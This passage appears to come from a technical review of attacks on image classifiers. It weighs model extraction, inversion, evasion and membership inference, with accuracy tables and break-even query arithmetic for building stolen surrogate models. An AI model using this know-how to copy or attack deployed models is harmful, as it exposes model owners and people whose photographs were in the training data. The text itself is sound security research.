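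Biton Dor and Mirsky's comparison also includes two attacks that train their generators differently. DeGAN first trains its generator on real images chosen to resemble the target's training data, whereas Truong and colleagues' generator starts without any. On CIFAR-10, DeGAN's transfer rate was 85%, compared with 35% for Truong and colleagues' attack. On clothing images both reached about 35%, and on monkey images both failed, with DeGAN's copies hardly more accurate than guessing. The two attacks differ in other ways, so the real images may not account for the whole gap on CIFAR-10. Still, the CIFAR-10 result fits with those of Sun and colleagues, whose generator learned to imitate unrelated photographs and produced surrogates that transferred well.

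The comparison also covers CloudLeak, which uses a pretrained model to make queries near the target's boundary. On CIFAR-10, its copy reached 36% accuracy from a set of a million images, compared with 75% for the boundary search that started from noise. Biton Dor and Mirsky found no working public code for CloudLeak, so they wrote their own version, and the gap may be due more to that version than to pretraining. Still, these results give no evidence that a pretrained model reliably leads to better queries.

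### Data from inversion

An attacker with few suitable images could use inversion to make more. Suya and colleagues say the attacker could use these images directly to prepare an evasion attack, or use them as queries to extract a copy of the model and then attack the copy. For the second use, they cite InverseNet, an extraction attack that Gong and colleagues published in 2021, which uses inverted training data to make better queries.

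An image from model inversion that doesn't resemble the person is useless for a breach of privacy, but it may still be a good query if the target model assigns it to the right person. Inversion methods that give up some success to keep images realistic may therefore be the wrong ones to borrow for evasion.

High-confidence images may be the wrong ones to train a copy on, however. Inversion searches for inputs that the target scores highly for a class, and Biton Dor and Mirsky's reversed search was a cruder version of this, with no generator or chosen class. Copies trained on its images transferred less well than copies trained on uncertain ones, by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 points on the monkey images. Adding a full set of confident images to the uncertain ones raised transfer by four points on clothing and two points on CIFAR-10, but doubled the number of queries. On this evidence, inverted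 images would be more useful alongside boundary queries than in place of them.

An attacker with access to a public image generator may not need inversion to obtain data. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, the attacker knows only the names of the target's classes, uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of each, and discards any that the target assigns to a different class. The attacker then picks a picture from each class and adds more and more random noise, collecting the noisy versions until the target's label changes. This is another borrowed boundary search, and it adds less typical examples to a set of pictures that would otherwise be too clear. Finally, the attacker removes images whose confidence vectors are unusual for their class.

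The table compares copies trained on these images with copies trained on the target's own training set, using the target's architecture.

| Task | Target's accuracy | Accuracy, generated images | Accuracy, real training set | Fidelity, generated images | Fidelity, real training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 82.6% | 85.3% | 83.7% | 89.4% |
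| Skin cancer | 92.3% | 90.1% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 92.8% |

The CIFAR-10 copy trained only on generated images came within three points of the accuracy, and six points of the fidelity, of a copy trained on the real data. However, the image generator was trained on a huge collection of pictures that may have included these datasets. An inversion attack has a clearer advantage when the target's classes are private, such as employees whom a public generator cannot depict from their names.

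These images come from text descriptions, and the target's answers serve mainly to filter and extend them. The results show that synthetic data can support extraction, but they don't test what inversion would add. High fidelity on ordinary test images is weak evidence that attacks will transfer.

### Taking turns

The last proposal runs extraction and inversion in a loop. The attacker makes a rough copy of the target, inverts the copy to get images, has the target label them, trains a better copy and repeats, paying only for the labels.

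This loop gains new information about the target only from those labels. Suppose again that the target recognises foxes by their ears, while the copy has learned to recognise them by their tails. If the attacker inverts the copy without requiring realistic images, the result may be an animal with a bushy tail and rounded ears. The target labels it a dog, and training on that label teaches the next copy not to rely on the tail. But if the attacker uses a generator that produces only natural-looking animals, every bushy-tailed fox will also have pointed ears. The target's label will match the copy's each time, and the attacker may conclude that the copy is excellent. Realistic generators have made inversion much better at faces, but they could hide the mistakes that make a copy unfit for evasion.

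LOKT, the label-only inversion attack, includes something close to one pass through this loop. The target labelled a second round of generated images, and the new surrogates trained on them were easier to invert than the first. This is a good sign that images made for inversion can improve a copy, at least for inversion. Nguyen and colleagues had no reason to measure how well adversarial examples transferred from the new surrogates, and their generator produced realistic images.

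### How many images a copy must serve

Suya and colleagues concede that combining extraction and inversion could take an unrealistic number of queries, even though the attacker needs to run the combined attack only once. Their example is DisGUIDE, which used at least four million queries on CIFAR-10 models. They call it an inversion attack, but its title ends with "Data-Free Model Extraction", and Biton Dor and Mirsky also treat it as extraction. The figure therefore covers only the queries used to copy a model, not any that inversion would add.

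Under the break-even rule for copies, the attacker must attack enough images for the queries saved to equal the queries used to build the copy. Hybrid-Square, the attack that tries transfer first, saved 2,200 queries per image in a targeted attack, so a surrogate that took four million queries to build would break even after about 1,818 images. The boundary-sampling copy, which took 820,000 queries, would break even after about 373.

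When any wrong class counted as success, the Square attack needed only 60 queries per image in the experiments of Tashiro and colleagues, so even a perfect surrogate could save no more than 59 queries per image.

| Price of the copy | Targeted attack (2,200 queries saved) | Any wrong class (at most 59 saved) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million queries (DisGUIDE) | 1,818 images | 67,800 images |
| 820,000 queries (boundary sampling) | 373 images | 13,900 images |

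The table is only an illustration, because its query counts are for copying CIFAR-10 classifiers, while the query savings come from ImageNet and depend on ready-made surrogates whose examples almost always transferred. Examples made on a stolen copy will usually transfer less often. DisGUIDE may also fail to produce a usable copy with the number of queries listed. In Biton Dor and Mirsky's tests on three targets, it used 20 million queries and its copies reached only 32% to 41% accuracy.

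A more serious problem with this arithmetic is that it compares the copy with having no surrogate at all. Many attackers can download one. If examples from a free surrogate work with probability $p_0$, those from the copy work with probability $p_1$, and a failure costs $q$ further queries, then the copy saves only

$$(p_1-p_0)\,q$$

more queries per image than the free surrogate. Take $p_0=0.60$, $p_1=0.82$ and $q=2{,}317$. The extra saving is about 510 queries, and the cheaper copy in the table pays for itself after roughly 1,600 images instead of 373. If the free surrogate does almost as well as the copy, as in Yuan and colleagues' tests, the copy will practically never repay its queries.

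An attacker may be able to send many queries while preparing but only one at the moment of attack. A copy of the target can then be worth making almost regardless of how many queries it takes. However, the owner may notice the extraction. As Biton Dor and Mirsky acknowledge, ordinary customers rarely send inputs for which the target's prediction is uncertain, so a large number of such inputs could reveal the attack.

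### Evasion in the service of privacy attacks

Evasion can also help attacks on privacy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, combined it with membership inference, in which the attacker tries to tell whether a particular photograph was in the training data. The attacker usually starts by training a local model on similar data and collecting its answers to images inside and outside its training set. The attacker then uses those answers to train a second classifier to recognise the kind of answers a model gives to its own training images.

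Liu and colleagues added another signal to membership inference. They ran the Square attack on each photograph until the target's label changed, then measured the straight-line distance between the original and the altered version. Earlier work had found that training images tend to be harder to push across the decision boundary. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the added signal raised the accuracy of membership inference from 66.4% to 85.1%, where guessing gives 50%. The method requires a full evasion attack on each photograph, whereas the usual one needs a single query.

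The same distances helped with property inference, where the attacker estimates, for example, what share of the training images show animals, raising accuracy from 89% to 96%. But when Liu and colleagues trained the target with differential privacy, the combined attack did much worse than the simple one in some tests, with accuracy falling from 89% to 61% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest privacy setting. They attribute this to noise in the target's outputs. The privacy training also left the classifier right on only about a third of test images, so this is hardly a practical defence. Still, the result shows that a second source of information can make an attack worse if it is mostly noise.

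The study deliberately leaves out model stealing. It defines a combination as one that keeps the main attack and its setting the same and adds help from another attack. It argues that stealing a model changes the setting by turning black-box access into white-box access. It acknowledges that this can strengthen many attacks, so the exclusion is not evidence that extraction doesn't help.

But the reason they give overstates what a thief obtains. White-box access to a copy doesn't reveal the target's internals, and the copy can be an especially poor substitute for questions about training data, because it was trained on different images. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* used its stolen CIFAR-10 copy to prepare a membership inference attack on the target. The attack's area under the ROC curve was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. The comparison attack, whose local model was trained on the target's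 own data, reached 0.67.
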